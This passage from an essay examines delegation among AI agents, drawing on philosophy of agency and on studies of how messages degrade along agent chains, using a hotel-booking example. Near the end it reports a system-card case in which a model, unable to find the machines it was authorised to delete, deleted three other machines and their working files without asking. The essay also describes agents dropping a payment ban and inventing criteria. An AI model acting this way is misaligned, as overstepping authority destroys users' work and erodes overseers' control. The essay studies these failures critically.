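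PROXY and PROXY-WEAK commit the middle agent to different things. Assuming everyone is sincere, a middle agent that carries out a PROXY of a request becomes committed to the recipient's doing what was requested, and one that carries out a PROXY of an assertion must believe the assertion. A PROXY-WEAK requires neither. If "hold a room" reaches the booking subagent as a PROXY and the booking site crashes, the lead agent should still be trying to get the room held. With a PROXY-WEAK, it could stop once it had delivered the message.

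Both definitions take it for granted that the agents have minds, because REQUEST and INFORM are both kinds of ATTEMPT. Leaving out timing and some qualifications, an attempt by x to achieve φ through an action e is:

ATTEMPT(x, e, φ, ψ) ≡ [BEL(x, ¬φ) ∧ GOAL(x, HAPPENS(e; ◊φ?)) ∧ INTEND(x, e; ψ?)]?; e

In words, x believes φ isn't yet true, wants e to lead to φ eventually, intends e to achieve at least ψ, and then does e. For a request, φ is that the recipient does the action and becomes committed to doing it, while ψ concerns what the recipient believes about the sender's goals. So the sender and the middle agent both need beliefs and intentions, and a recipient that responds as the definition requires needs beliefs and commitments too. Even in the weak version, Richardson must intend Cox to believe something, though he needn't want Cox to go.

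INTEND is in turn defined as a persistent goal of doing something knowingly. An agent with a persistent goal believes it hasn't yet reached the goal, and keeps it until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for having it has gone. This definition suits "hold a room" better than "don't pay until I say so", because nobody has paid when the task starts, so the restriction is already being met. The restriction has to be part of a larger goal, such as finishing the booking without an unapproved payment. Otherwise a system built on these definitions could remain committed to holding the room while treating the restriction as already satisfied.

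On Searle's view, no program has ever performed either act. Dennett could say that an agent has performed a PROXY if treating it as committed to the result predicts its behavior well. Even someone who sides with Searle could use the definitions as a specification and check whether the lead agent keeps working on the booking after sending the note. For the payment, it would make sense to combine the two acts. The note should make clear that the order comes from the user, so that the subagent knows whose approval it needs, and the lead agent should still check that nobody has charged her card.

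### Messages that nobody reads

In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), Fenoglio takes a much stricter view. He holds that only people can enforce standards of correctness on what a language model writes, that only they are accountable for it, and that the text counts as communication only if people take it up. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought communication is complete only when a receiver understands it, and on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thought speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Fenoglio says a more capable model wouldn't change any of this, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

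He describes the work of AI agents as delegated human agency. People set the goals, limits and stopping conditions, and the system acts within them. Even when the system exceeds its limits, he thinks it is pursuing a human goal without supervision rather than adopting one of its own. He considers messages between agents meaningful as long as people interpret the results and answer for them at some stage. Taking people out of one step only postpones the interpretation. If no human ever reads an exchange or acts on it, it may have effects but has no communicative standing.

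Suppose the hotel errand takes forty messages among six agents, and the user reads only the last one: "Room held at the Hotel Linden, 14 and 15 May, not paid." If the booking subagent instead pays at noon, it makes its mistake then, because she had already told the agents not to pay and they had the order in a form they could follow. This is hard to explain if the other thirty-nine messages get their standing from her reading the last one. Whether "Do not submit payment" was an instruction would then depend on something that happens hours later. If she lost her phone at one and nobody ever read the exchange, it would be hard to say that the subagent had disobeyed an instruction.

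Fenoglio could say that somebody would eventually act on the booking, even if it were only a receptionist keeping the room free. But if that is enough, almost every chain that affects anyone has standing, and his condition excludes very little. He could instead say that the daughter's uptake covers only the message she reads. Then the note about the 8 has no standing, even though it may be the reason her mother didn't get a quieter room.

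Ludwig's account handles the payment instruction better because it depends on what the principal did beforehand. Lewis's statement could commit Obama without his hearing it, and the note can likewise carry out an order the user has already given without her reading it. Fenoglio is more persuasive about details that the user never authorised. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue similarly that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. The user can't accept or reject the minimum rating of 8 if the final reply leaves it out. If the reply adds "I only looked at hotels that guests rated 8 or higher for quiet", she can let the choice stand or ask about the guesthouse.

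## Whether a reason can pass through someone who does not know it

The user wants a room because her mother is having an operation. The booking subagent reserves one, but the lead agent never told it about the operation. Even if the instruction counts as the user's, in the way a spokesperson's words count as the principal's, the subagent may not be reserving the room for her reason. Perhaps only the agents that knew about the operation acted for that reason.

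Anyone can justify a person's action with a reason she never thought of, but explaining what she was trying to do seems to require a reason she had herself. Donald Davidson, for example, held that the reason that explains an action shows what the agent saw in it. In *Entitlement to Reasons for Action*, however, Roth (2017) argues that people sometimes act for reasons that only somebody else has.

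### Moving a sofa to make way for a fridge

Roth starts with a case involving only one person. A man decides to move his sofa to the edge of the living room to make way for a new fridge. When he later moves the sofa, he is daydreaming about something else. If someone asked why he was moving it, the right answer would still be that he was making way for the fridge.

The fridge determines whether he succeeds, even though it doesn't guide his movements the way wanting a speaker's attention guides how high someone raises her hand in a seminar. If he leaves the sofa where the fridge can't get past, he will have to try again.

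Roth thinks that carrying out an earlier decision could become a man's only reason for moving a sofa if his therapist had told him to practise following through on his intentions. But most people who move a sofa aren't working on their willpower, and if one of them said he was doing it because he had decided to, we would ask why he had decided that.

Roth calls the man's relation to his reason "entitlement" and doesn't offer a theory of it, but he expects one to be largely historical and causal. The man had the fridge in mind when he made the decision he is now carrying out, but the booking subagent never had the operation in mind, so Roth needs a second case.

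### The driver and the navigator

Two people are driving to a conference downtown. The navigator says to turn left, and the driver does. She plans to get onto Dunedin and then take High Street, but he doesn't know the route. Roth claims that the driver is turning left in order to take High Street downtown, even though only the navigator has that reason. He can ask her why he is turning left, and she can tell him.

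Suppose he mishears "left" as "west" and turns right, which happens to be west. High Street isn't in that direction, so they have to double back or find another route. He may not be to blame, but Roth says he has failed at what he was doing, and that her reasons for choosing the route make it a failure.

This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that he was trying to do as she said, because he failed at that too. A better test is a case Roth mentions in passing, in which she misspeaks. If she says "right" when she means "left", a driver who turns right has done as she said but gone the wrong way. Similarly, the lead agent might write "15 and 16 May" when the user said the 14th and 15th. A subagent that books the later dates has followed its instructions, but the booking is wrong because it doesn't match the user's request, which the subagent never saw.

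A critic could reply that the trip has gone wrong but the driver hasn't. Roth considers a similar view, that only the pair of them are turning left in order to reach High Street. He answers that they turn left only because the driver does, so we still have to explain how her reason bears on his part. Story, in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, would go further, since he doubts that one person's agency always has clear boundaries with another's. But a bricklayer can build a good wall in a place the architect chose badly, so the standard for a whole project isn't automatically the standard for each person's part in it. The critic's weaker claim may be enough for the user, because if she and the agents are arranging a room together, her reason determines whether the arrangement succeeds.

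Roth accepts that people sometimes turn left in order to comply. A driver who has realised that he doesn't take directions from women seriously might make a point of doing what his navigator says. People also say "because you told me to", but usually after something has gone wrong, as when a navigator who has misspoken asks the driver why he turned. Roth thinks compliance stays in the background when things go smoothly.

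Roth argues that the navigator's reliability normally answers doubts about her directions and isn't itself a reason for the driver to turn. A driver who cared only about her reliability would treat her as a black box that gives correct directions. That attitude might suit a passenger in the back seat, but the driver "looks through" the instruction to its point. If they seem to be going north and he thought downtown was south, he may ask whether she has noticed, which he would have no need to do if his only aim were to obey.

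### Which reasons get through

The navigator may have other reasons for choosing High Street. In Roth's example, the route passes a café where her former partner is sitting outside, and she would enjoy tormenting him by driving past with someone else. Roth thinks the driver clearly isn't turning left to torment him. He tentatively suggests that one person's reason can explain another's action only if it serves an end they share. By that test, if the lead agent favoured a partner hotel because its developer earned a commission, a subagent that booked the hotel wouldn't be acting for the commission, because the commission doesn't help get the user a quiet room.

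The mother's operation is a harder case than High Street. Taking High Street is a means of getting downtown, whereas the operation is what the room is for. Roth discusses a similar case in which the driver wants to visit a museum downtown and the navigator wants to see a game but hasn't said so. Roth isn't sure whether the driver is turning left in order to get her to the game. Getting her there isn't a means of getting downtown, but it might affect which part of downtown suits them.

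So Roth's argument applies most clearly to the reasons for choosing the Linden, which is quiet and near the clinic, as the user asked. He would be less sure about the operation, though his point about the game counts in its favour. The operation helps settle the choice between the fourth-floor room and the one beside the bus stop, so a subagent that doesn't know about it can choose the wrong room.

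The driver's own knowledge can also cancel the entitlement. Suppose he has learned that High Street is closed, but the navigator hasn't. If he has forgotten, or can't tell that she is heading there, Roth calls this a glitch and thinks he is still turning left for her reason. In the same way, someone who has forgotten that the beer is gone can still open the fridge in order to get one. But if the driver remembers the closure, can easily see where they are going and turns anyway, it no longer makes sense to say that he is turning in order to take High Street. Roth is inclined to say the same if the navigator tricked him into missing her plan.

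If the lead agent's note only names the Linden, a subagent that books it despite the builders drilling next door doesn't know that the user wants quiet, so it can't tell that the drilling is a problem. If the note says that the user wants quiet, and the subagent takes in a warning about the drilling but books anyway, it is hard to say it booked the Linden for the quiet. Telling an agent the reason allows it to notice a problem, but doesn't guarantee that it will act for that reason.

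### Acting on another person's intention

Roth (2004) had argued in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* that one person can act directly on another's intention. If someone decides on Monday to go shopping on Friday, she doesn't normally have to decide again when Friday comes. Roth calls deciding again "re-issuing" the intention, and if people always had to do it, their intentions would never settle anything.

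Roth thinks the same can happen between people. If Lisa tells him to go to the store, he can go without deliberating, because she has already settled the matter. She can correct him if he does something other than what she intended. If someone keeps asking him why he is going, he may soon have to refer them to her.

Roth adds two conditions. Lisa has to communicate her intention, and the person acting on it has to intend to go to the store too, although his intention only preserves and carries out hers. He doesn't have to know whose intention it is. Roth imagines someone who takes orders over a special phone line from a superior he can't identify. So not knowing who the user is wouldn't prevent a subagent from acting on her intention.

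Communication must also pass on more than content, or a command would be no different from a suggestion. When someone tells you the time, she gives you something to believe, not just a proposition to consider, and normally you believe it straight away. Roth thinks one person can pass an intention to another in the same way.

On this view, an agent can reword an instruction without becoming the source of the intention behind it. When the lead agent writes "Do not submit payment until the user approves", it changes the wording but not the user's decision. But the minimum score of 8 comes from the lead agent's own intention, if it can intend anything, so the subagent that applies it acts on that intention rather than the user's.

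Roth thinks the simplest source of authority to settle what someone else will do is that person's assent, which can be implicit. He develops this in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (Roth, 2014), where one person's authority to settle a question goes with the other's entitlement to rely on her judgement. Roth says that if Sue simply had a compulsion to walk whenever Bob did, and Bob relied on it, he would be manipulating her rather than sharing an activity with her. It is unclear whether a model trained to follow instructions has assented to anything.

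### What testimony preserves

Roth bases the comparison between memory and communication on the work of the philosopher Tyler Burge. In a long proof, a mathematician may use line 3 again at line 40. Her memory keeps the line available, together with whatever originally justified it, but doesn't give her a new reason to believe it. Burge calls this purely preservative memory.

*Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* (Malmgren 2006) explains that Burge thought learning from other people normally works in the same way. You have to hear or read the words, but perceiving them adds nothing to the justification. You are entitled by default to rely on your own understanding and on the rationality of the person telling you. If all goes well, you can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word with the same warrant she has, even if you couldn't follow her proof.

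Malmgren disagrees, arguing that perceiving what someone said is part of what justifies your belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge later decided it was a large mistake to think testimony could give knowledge that didn't depend on the senses. He still thought that people are entitled to accept what others tell them without first inferring that the speaker is trustworthy. Roth doesn't need the claim that Burge abandoned. He asks whether one person's reasons can explain what another does, and the answer doesn't depend on whether hearing the words adds any justification.

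Malmgren quotes Burge's requirement that a purely preservative process "introduces no subject matter". Copying the user's conversation into a forked subagent meets this requirement, and a faithful rewording of the ban on payment might too, but adding a guest rating doesn't.

The entitlement to rely on a source's rationality is harder to apply to AI agents. Burge argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, points out that this argument would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob as well as a human being. But he doubts that it works, because something can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. A rabbit's danger detector may go off mostly when there is no danger, and still be useful because it saves enough rabbits.

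With language models, the earlier step, from intelligibility to rationality, is also in doubt. A lead agent can write an intelligible note whether or not it is rational. If Searle is right that a program understands nothing, such a note may be evidence only that rational people wrote the training text, which wouldn't justify trusting the agent's choice of an 8.

### Whether an AI agent is more like the driver or the car

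Roth's argument is about people, and he doesn't extend it to AI agents. The driver in his example doesn't know the route but would understand it if the navigator explained it, and he intends to turn left. The car also turns left, but nobody thinks it does so in order to take High Street.

On Searle's view, the booking subagent, like the car, has no intentions of its own, so it can't preserve and carry out the user's intention as Roth requires. Roth says that if an earlier decision only caused him to act, without entitling him to rely on it, his action would be "a mechanical affair". If Searle is right, telling the subagent about the operation wouldn't help, because it couldn't act for that reason or any other.

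The user's reason could still explain what happened. A driver's reason for going downtown explains why the car is on High Street, although the car has no reasons. Similarly, Searle could say that the user is holding a room through a complicated tool, and that she is doing so because of her mother's operation.

Under Dennett's view, the subagent's behaviour matters more. Suppose the only room left is on the fourth floor and there is no lift. Instead of booking it, the subagent asks the lead agent whether the guest can manage the stairs. If the best way to predict what the subagent does is to treat it as trying to serve the purpose of the instruction, Dennett would accept that it is trying to do so. Searle would say that it only behaves as if it were.

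Dennett's test can also count against attributing the reason to a subagent. A subagent that receives a single note, makes the booking and stops would do exactly the same if the room were for a wedding, so saying it acted because of the operation doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Dennett could attribute the reason to the whole chain, but only if a different reason would have led at least one agent in it to act differently.

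Roth thinks the navigator's reasons can regulate what the driver does, presumably because the two can communicate. An ordinary subagent can reply with a question instead of a confirmation, and the lead agent still has the conversation in which the user mentioned the operation. But if the surgeon reschedules the operation after the subagent has finished, telling the lead agent won't affect the booking until it sends another agent to change it. The user's reason has more influence on the outcome in a system where subagents can ask questions and receive corrections, whatever we decide about their minds.

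### Lusson's vicarious action

Lusson's *Vicarious Actions and Social Teleology* (2021) also argues that other people's purposes and reasons can explain what someone does, but bases this on the demand that leads to the action. An agent acts vicariously when she acts in response to a demand from another agent who knew that the demand was likely to succeed. The main condition applies to the person who makes the demand. The definition doesn't require the person who responds to see the reason behind the demand or to share an end with whoever made it.

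Lusson's definition therefore covers cases that Roth excludes. A bank clerk who hands money to an armed robber is responding to a demand that the robber knew would probably work. The navigator also knew that the driver would probably turn left, so her wish to torment her former partner might count as a purpose of his turn. The definition would need a further limit to exclude that purpose. It would also need one to exclude the developer's commission, if the lead agent's demand for a partner hotel counts as the company's own.

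Applying the definition to AI agents is again an inference. Searle would object that the subagent can't act vicariously because it doesn't act at all. But someone who accepts a modest idea of agency, such as the one Butlin applies to systems that learn from the effects of their outputs, could say that the subagent acts in response to a demand without understanding its point. So a machine can satisfy Lusson's account more easily than Roth's, as long as a person makes the demand.

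In the hotel example, the user makes only the first demand. The lead agent makes the next one, and the user may not know that it has subagents. If the definition applies to each link in the chain separately, the lead agent must know that its own demand is likely to succeed. On Searle's view it knows nothing, so the subagent's action can't be vicarious. Dennett could say that the lead agent does know, if attributing that knowledge explains how it writes its instructions. But then the subagent's action would have the lead agent's purpose, and it would take a further argument to show that the action also has the user's purpose.

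The definition could instead apply to the user's original demand. If a hotel guest phones reception for towels, she can know that somebody will probably bring them without knowing which receptionist will pass on the request or how. The housekeeper who brings them is responding to the guest's demand. The booking subagent could likewise be responding to the user when it holds a room and waits for her approval before paying. This reading covers anything the user asked for, even if the lead agent rephrased it, but not the score of 8.

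She doesn't need to know who makes the later demands, then, but it may matter that she doesn't know how many there are. Suppose each handoff has a 95 per cent chance of passing on her request correctly, independently of the others, and one bad handoff ruins it. The request then has about a 77 per cent chance of arriving intact after five handoffs, and less than a 50 per cent chance after fourteen. If she thinks she is dealing with a single agent, she may be confident that her demand will succeed when it probably won't. She wouldn't know that it was likely to succeed, so under Lusson's definition the last agent wouldn't be acting vicariously for her, even if the room turned out to be right.

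## How well models copy a message from one to the next

The 95 per cent chance of getting a request through each handoff was an invented figure. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured real losses by having agents only pass on a message. The picture of agents as letter carriers should fit this task best, because the agents don't have to choose or book a hotel.

### Twelve facts and six handoffs

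A program wrote each of Zeng's briefs from twelve invented facts about a software migration, an emergency or a delivery. A software brief might name the person in charge and the reviewer, give a deadline and a budget, and forbid a certain kind of rollback. The first agent rewrote the whole brief in an assigned format. Each of the next five agents saw only the previous agent's message and rewrote it in the same format.

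Zeng tried five formats. Two were ordinary prose, one of which came with an added instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word. Another was JSON, which puts values in labelled fields. It had six fixed fields, such as "people" and "prohibitions". A fourth format used lines of subject, predicate and object, and the last used lines that paired a label with a value.

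After every handoff, a strong model read only the message and answered one question about each of the twelve facts, or replied that the message didn't contain the answer. A program compared its answers with the original list. Agents could therefore paraphrase without losing marks.

DeepSeek-v4-flash, the stronger of the two models that Zeng tested as carriers, relayed 100 briefs in each format. After six handoffs it had kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format, and all of them in prose with the added instruction. Most of the loss came at the first rewriting. With labels and values, for example, 2.7 per cent of the facts were missing or wrong after the first message, and almost nothing changed after that. Only free prose kept losing facts along the chain, and it lost just 0.4 percentage points in total. When Zeng also had each agent name the most urgent item before rewriting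 the brief, the messages got 24 to 53 per cent longer, but recall barely changed.

The weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion parameters, ended with between 61 and 82 per cent of the facts, depending on the format. In JSON it lost a fifth of them at the first rewriting, then only 4.7 percentage points over the next five. In prose with the added instruction it began at 96 per cent and lost 14.5 points. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed fields give each fact a stable place, but with only one such format tested, it is hard to be sure. The two models also come from different families and ran on different software, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

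These agents do more than carry a sealed letter, because they have to sort facts by kind, for example by putting "no rollback" under "prohibitions". But the man in Searle's Chinese room could do the same sorting with a good enough rulebook, so the high scores don't count against Searle.

### A wrong name

Zeng also tested what happens to a mistake. After the third handoff in Qwen's chains, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with another plausible one, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". Each chain then continued in two versions, one with the right name and one with the wrong one. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often, in 86 to 100 per cent. Zeng found no sign that the error damaged the other eleven facts.

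The agents preserved what was in the message, whether or not it should have been there. A perfect copyist would also pass on any wrong date that the lead agent had written. A human clerk who understood every word of the brief would have passed on "Hassan Petrov" too, because nothing else in the brief showed who was really in charge and the clerk couldn't have looked it up. The error therefore doesn't show that the agents failed to understand the brief.

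The experiment shows that a model can copy a message faithfully without understanding what the message should have said. A test of understanding would need an error that conflicts with something else in the brief, such as a departure date before the arrival date. Zeng didn't try such an error and didn't run the experiment on the stronger model.

### When the words have to change

Models copy messages much less accurately when each agent has to reword them. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times. They mainly used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In one chain through Thai, Llama started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000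 car. After ten rounds, the story was about a bus fined $50,000 because a rock came loose from it. After a hundred, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock.

The figure of 50,000 stayed the same through all hundred rounds, but the fine turned into compensation. Zeng suspects a similar problem in Qwen's messages, which sometimes kept the right names and numbers but muddled how they were related. A booking request could go wrong in the same way if the agent received the hotel, the dates and the word "approval" but assumed that approval had already been given.

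Mohamed and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the claims in each version against the original. Llama's accuracy on the news items fell about four and a half times as steeply with translation through Thai as with translation through French. The least accurate chains mixed Llama and Mistral and passed each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, their accuracy had fallen to 5.4 per cent.

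These models had instructions to preserve all the original meaning, so telling an agent to be faithful doesn't guarantee that it will be. Stricter instructions helped, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chains dipped over the first two rounds and then held steady, much as it did in Zeng's stronger chains.

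According to Zeng, such collapses need either a weak model or a task that transforms the text. The translation chains had both, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Accuracy also fell when Mohamed and colleagues had the models rephrase news items in English, so translation isn't the only cause.

### What the agents are told to do

An agent may also drop details because someone has told it to choose which ones to pass on. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share "the important parts" with the next agent. They ran a hundred chains of a hundred steps each. Of 26 details in the story, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first twenty steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, but quotations and percentages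 rarely did, and half the hedges were gone after one step.

The agents were following their instructions, so it would be unfair to call this bad copying. But nobody had told them that a place name was important and a hedge wasn't. That preference came from the model and affected every message in the chain.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began 4.81 points apart and ended 0.60 apart, all of them moderately confident. The test used statements, but if the same happens to orders, "don't pay until I say so" and "I'd rather you didn't pay yet" could sound much alike by the time they reach the last agent, although only the first forbids payment.

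Another text set out three views on data privacy without recommending any. On average, less than one of the three views survived, while words and phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from about 1.1 to 3.1 per cent of the text. The chain had turned a description of a disagreement into something closer to advice, which no person had given. The advice was mild, and a model that rated the final texts found little open advocacy in them.

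For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people to read either the original or the chain's output, which a last agent had rewritten for a human audience. Readers found this version more credible and polished but less balanced, and they remembered the facts less well. A user who reads only the final reply may therefore struggle to notice that anything is missing.

Posts that expressed anxiety about a new job changed tone more when the last agent rewrote them for a human reader than they had over a hundred handoffs. Of these posts, 96 per cent still read as anxious after the handoffs, but only 27 per cent did after the rewrite, and most of the others had become hopeful.

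*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a direct test of the instruction to be accurate. It repeated an earlier telephone game in which fifteen agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, relayed a text in their own words. Agents in some chains were told to be as accurate as possible, some were told to be as inaccurate as possible, and some were told nothing about accuracy. There were a hundred chains of each kind, built from twenty texts. Messages drifted from the original meaning significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate. The difference between the other two kinds of chain was not significant, but it was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.079), so they may still differ. The test also used a model that is now old.

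Zeng's agents had instructions to reissue the complete brief and, in the format that scored 100 per cent, to keep names and numbers word for word. Those scores show how well a strong model can copy a message when instructed to do so. An agent's fidelity depends partly on its instructions, whereas a paper letter stays the same whatever the postman is told. The user in the hotel example never sees the instructions that her lead agent gives to other agents.

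### Three per cent at every link

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple formula for how much of a person's intent a chain of agents loses. If each link loses a share e of what reaches it, then the share lost after k links is:

1 − (1 − e)^k

Suppose e is 0.03, so each link loses 3 per cent of what reaches it. Then 97 per cent is left after one link, 94.1 per cent after two, 85.9 per cent after five and 73.7 per cent after ten. The 3 per cent is an illustration, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't come from any measurement.

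The formula works only if every link loses the same share of the facts it receives. The losses in most of Zeng's chains did not follow this pattern. DeepSeek lost 2.7 per cent of the facts when it first rewrote a brief as labels and values. At that rate it would have lost 15 per cent after six handoffs, but the loss stayed at about 2.7 per cent. Qwen lost 20 per cent in its first JSON message, which would leave 26 per cent after six handoffs, but about 75 per cent remained. The formula comes close for Qwen's prose with the added instruction, where the first loss was 3.8 per cent. It gives 79 per cent remaining after six handoffs, and Zeng measured 82 per cent.

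The misfit probably arises because some facts are harder to pass on than others. Facts that don't suit the format tend to drop out straight away, and the rest are easier to copy. Of the facts that were right in Qwen's first JSON message, 94 per cent were still right in the sixth. The library story followed the same pattern. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the number of details fell quickly from 26 to about nine and stayed there, whereas a steady loss of 3 per cent per step would leave 14 after twenty steps and about one after a hundred.

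It is also odd to speak of losing 14 per cent of an intention. If a request has twelve parts and only the ban on payment is lost, the loss counts as about 8 per cent, but the user's card gets charged. Even the 2.7 per cent that DeepSeek lost is roughly one fact in every three briefs. Whether that matters depends on which fact is lost, and an average can't show that.

### Passing on what an agent has to work out

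Everything Zeng's agents needed to pass on was in the brief from the start. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules to study knowledge that agents first had to discover. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps show where to set the dials. A designer could state the rules of each game in 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 96 per cent of attempts with that statement and in less than 1 per cent without it.

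Liu compared one agent that made eight attempts and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models, five GPT models and one from DeepSeek, did worse in the chain. The chains lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience. By the end, most chains had done about as well as the single agent had after four attempts.

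Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Liu took the ten games in which one of the strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost the most, and compared its scores out of five over the last four attempts. The ordinary chain averaged 1.65. When the agent writing each note could also read the full record of every earlier attempt, the average rose to 3.47, although the notes didn't get longer. When new agents received the record itself instead of a note, they averaged 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24, so the change of agent didn't cause the loss.

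The agents were fairly good at preserving what the previous note contained. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89 per cent of the time. But a missing rule turned up in the next note only 14 per cent of the time, and the next writer corrected a wrong one only 16 per cent of the time. The agents could make those corrections because each one played the game itself and could see that the note was wrong. Zeng's agents could check the name only against the message that contained it.

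A user's wishes can be like the hidden rules. Suppose she turns down one hotel because of its front steps, and a week later another because the only available room is upstairs. An agent that has seen both conversations might guess that her mother can't manage stairs. But if a different agent handles each conversation and leaves only the note "user rejected this hotel", no later agent can make the connection, however carefully it copies the note. In Liu's games, asking for a better kind of note helped little, but letting the writer read the full record helped a lot. This is a good reason to keep the user's own messages available to every agent that has to summarise them.

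In Liu's title, "understood" means only that an agent had worked out a rule well enough to state it or act on it. Searle wouldn't count that as understanding.

### Full marks without an intention

Tests like Zeng's are good evidence about content. If a reader can answer the same twelve questions from the sixth message as from the original brief, those twelve facts have survived, whatever gave the words their meaning. Low scores are also evidence about intentions. If the ban on payment is missing from the last message, the agent that reads it can't be following the ban.

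High scores show less about whether an intention gets through, because a program generated Zeng's briefs and nobody wanted the migrations or deliveries they described. DeepSeek's best chains got full marks, but there was no human intention behind the messages they relayed. Zeng's last agent also did nothing but write a message.

The scoring also doesn't show whether an order was passed on as an order. A grader deciding whether a brief allows a rollback could mark both "do not roll back" and "the team was once told not to roll back" as "no", though the second only reports an order.

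The questions also did not cover anything that an agent might have added. A message that kept all twelve facts but added a new requirement would still have scored 100 per cent, so the lead agent in the hotel example would lose no marks for inventing a minimum rating of 8. Zeng's agents had little reason to invent anything, because their only job was to rewrite the brief.

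## What changes when agents divide up a task

Zeng's agents only had to rewrite a brief. The lead agent in the hotel example has to split one request into two jobs, write instructions for each and interpret the results, so it has many more chances to depart from what the user wanted.

An agent can fill a gap in its instructions, as when it turns "quiet" into a guest rating of 8. It can drop a restriction, such as the ban on payment. It can pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal, for instance by collecting more reviews while someone else books the last quiet room. It can also do things nobody asked for in order to finish the job. A single errand can go wrong in all four ways at once.

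### Reading the request

Before delegating, the lead agent has to work out what the user wants now. Suppose she first asked for a room with a kitchen and later said not to bother, because her mother would eat at the clinic. An agent that still filters for kitchens is serving a purpose she has given up.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested how well single agents cope with changing requirements. They turned coding, mathematics, database and other tasks into conversations in which a simulated user repeatedly adds, withdraws or replaces requirements. The grader marks the agent's work against the final set. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the mark.

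All eight models did worse when the user changed her mind during a conversation than when they received the final requirements in a single message. In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks they got completely right fell by 34 to 45 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59.2 to 18.4 per cent. The length of the conversations explains little of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 for the single message, 0.734 for a long conversation in which the user never changed her mind, and 0.469 for an equally long one in which she did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a low score doesn't prove that a withdrawn wish caused any particular error.

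Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old wish and the new one. A separate model that kept a list of the current requirements raised one agent's score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent the exact final list raised that to 0.549, still far below its score without the old conversation.

These agents didn't delegate, but the result complicates the advice to give every agent the user's own messages. A subagent that starts with a fresh prompt never sees the kitchen, while a fork copies the whole conversation and has to notice that the kitchen no longer matters.

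### Settling what was vague

The lead agent booking a room must either ask the user what she means by "quiet" and "near" or decide for itself. If it decides, it adds a standard she didn't set and drops some options she might have accepted, such as a silent guesthouse with too few ratings. That isn't always a fault, since delegating the booking would save her little work if she had to settle every detail.

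The lead agent can also leave the gap for a subagent to fill. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation. When one person has much more experience and authority than another, she may assume that he knows things he doesn't, and he may be reluctant to question her. They expect similar trouble between AI agents, because models are inclined to go along with instructions. If the lead agent writes only "find somewhere quiet", the subagent may pick its own standard of quiet without asking, although it knows less about the user than the lead agent does.

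Agents sometimes treat a specific instruction they can't carry out as if it left the choice to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a user who named three virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and authorised the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete them. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, shut down what was running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be gone. The request was clear, and Sol should have reported that it couldn't find the machines.

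### Splitting the job

A list of subtasks can specify what each agent should do without specifying what it is allowed to do. Tomašev and colleagues stress that a delegator hands over responsibility and authority as well as work. In the hotel example, the user gave the lead agent authority to hold a room but not to pay. A plan that reads "1. find hotels, 2. book one" loses that distinction before the lead agent writes to anyone.

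Splitting a job also creates aims that the user never had. When she wants a room, the search subagent is supposed to produce a list, which is worth having only as long as it helps with the original task, like the dam that Dennett's survival robot guards. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), following Arike and colleagues (2025), describes "goal drift" as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent needs the name of an actress to answer a question and finds it in its first search, but then runs three more searches about the same film. In a team, an agent assigned to check answers may keep rejecting correct ones, so the others redo finished work.

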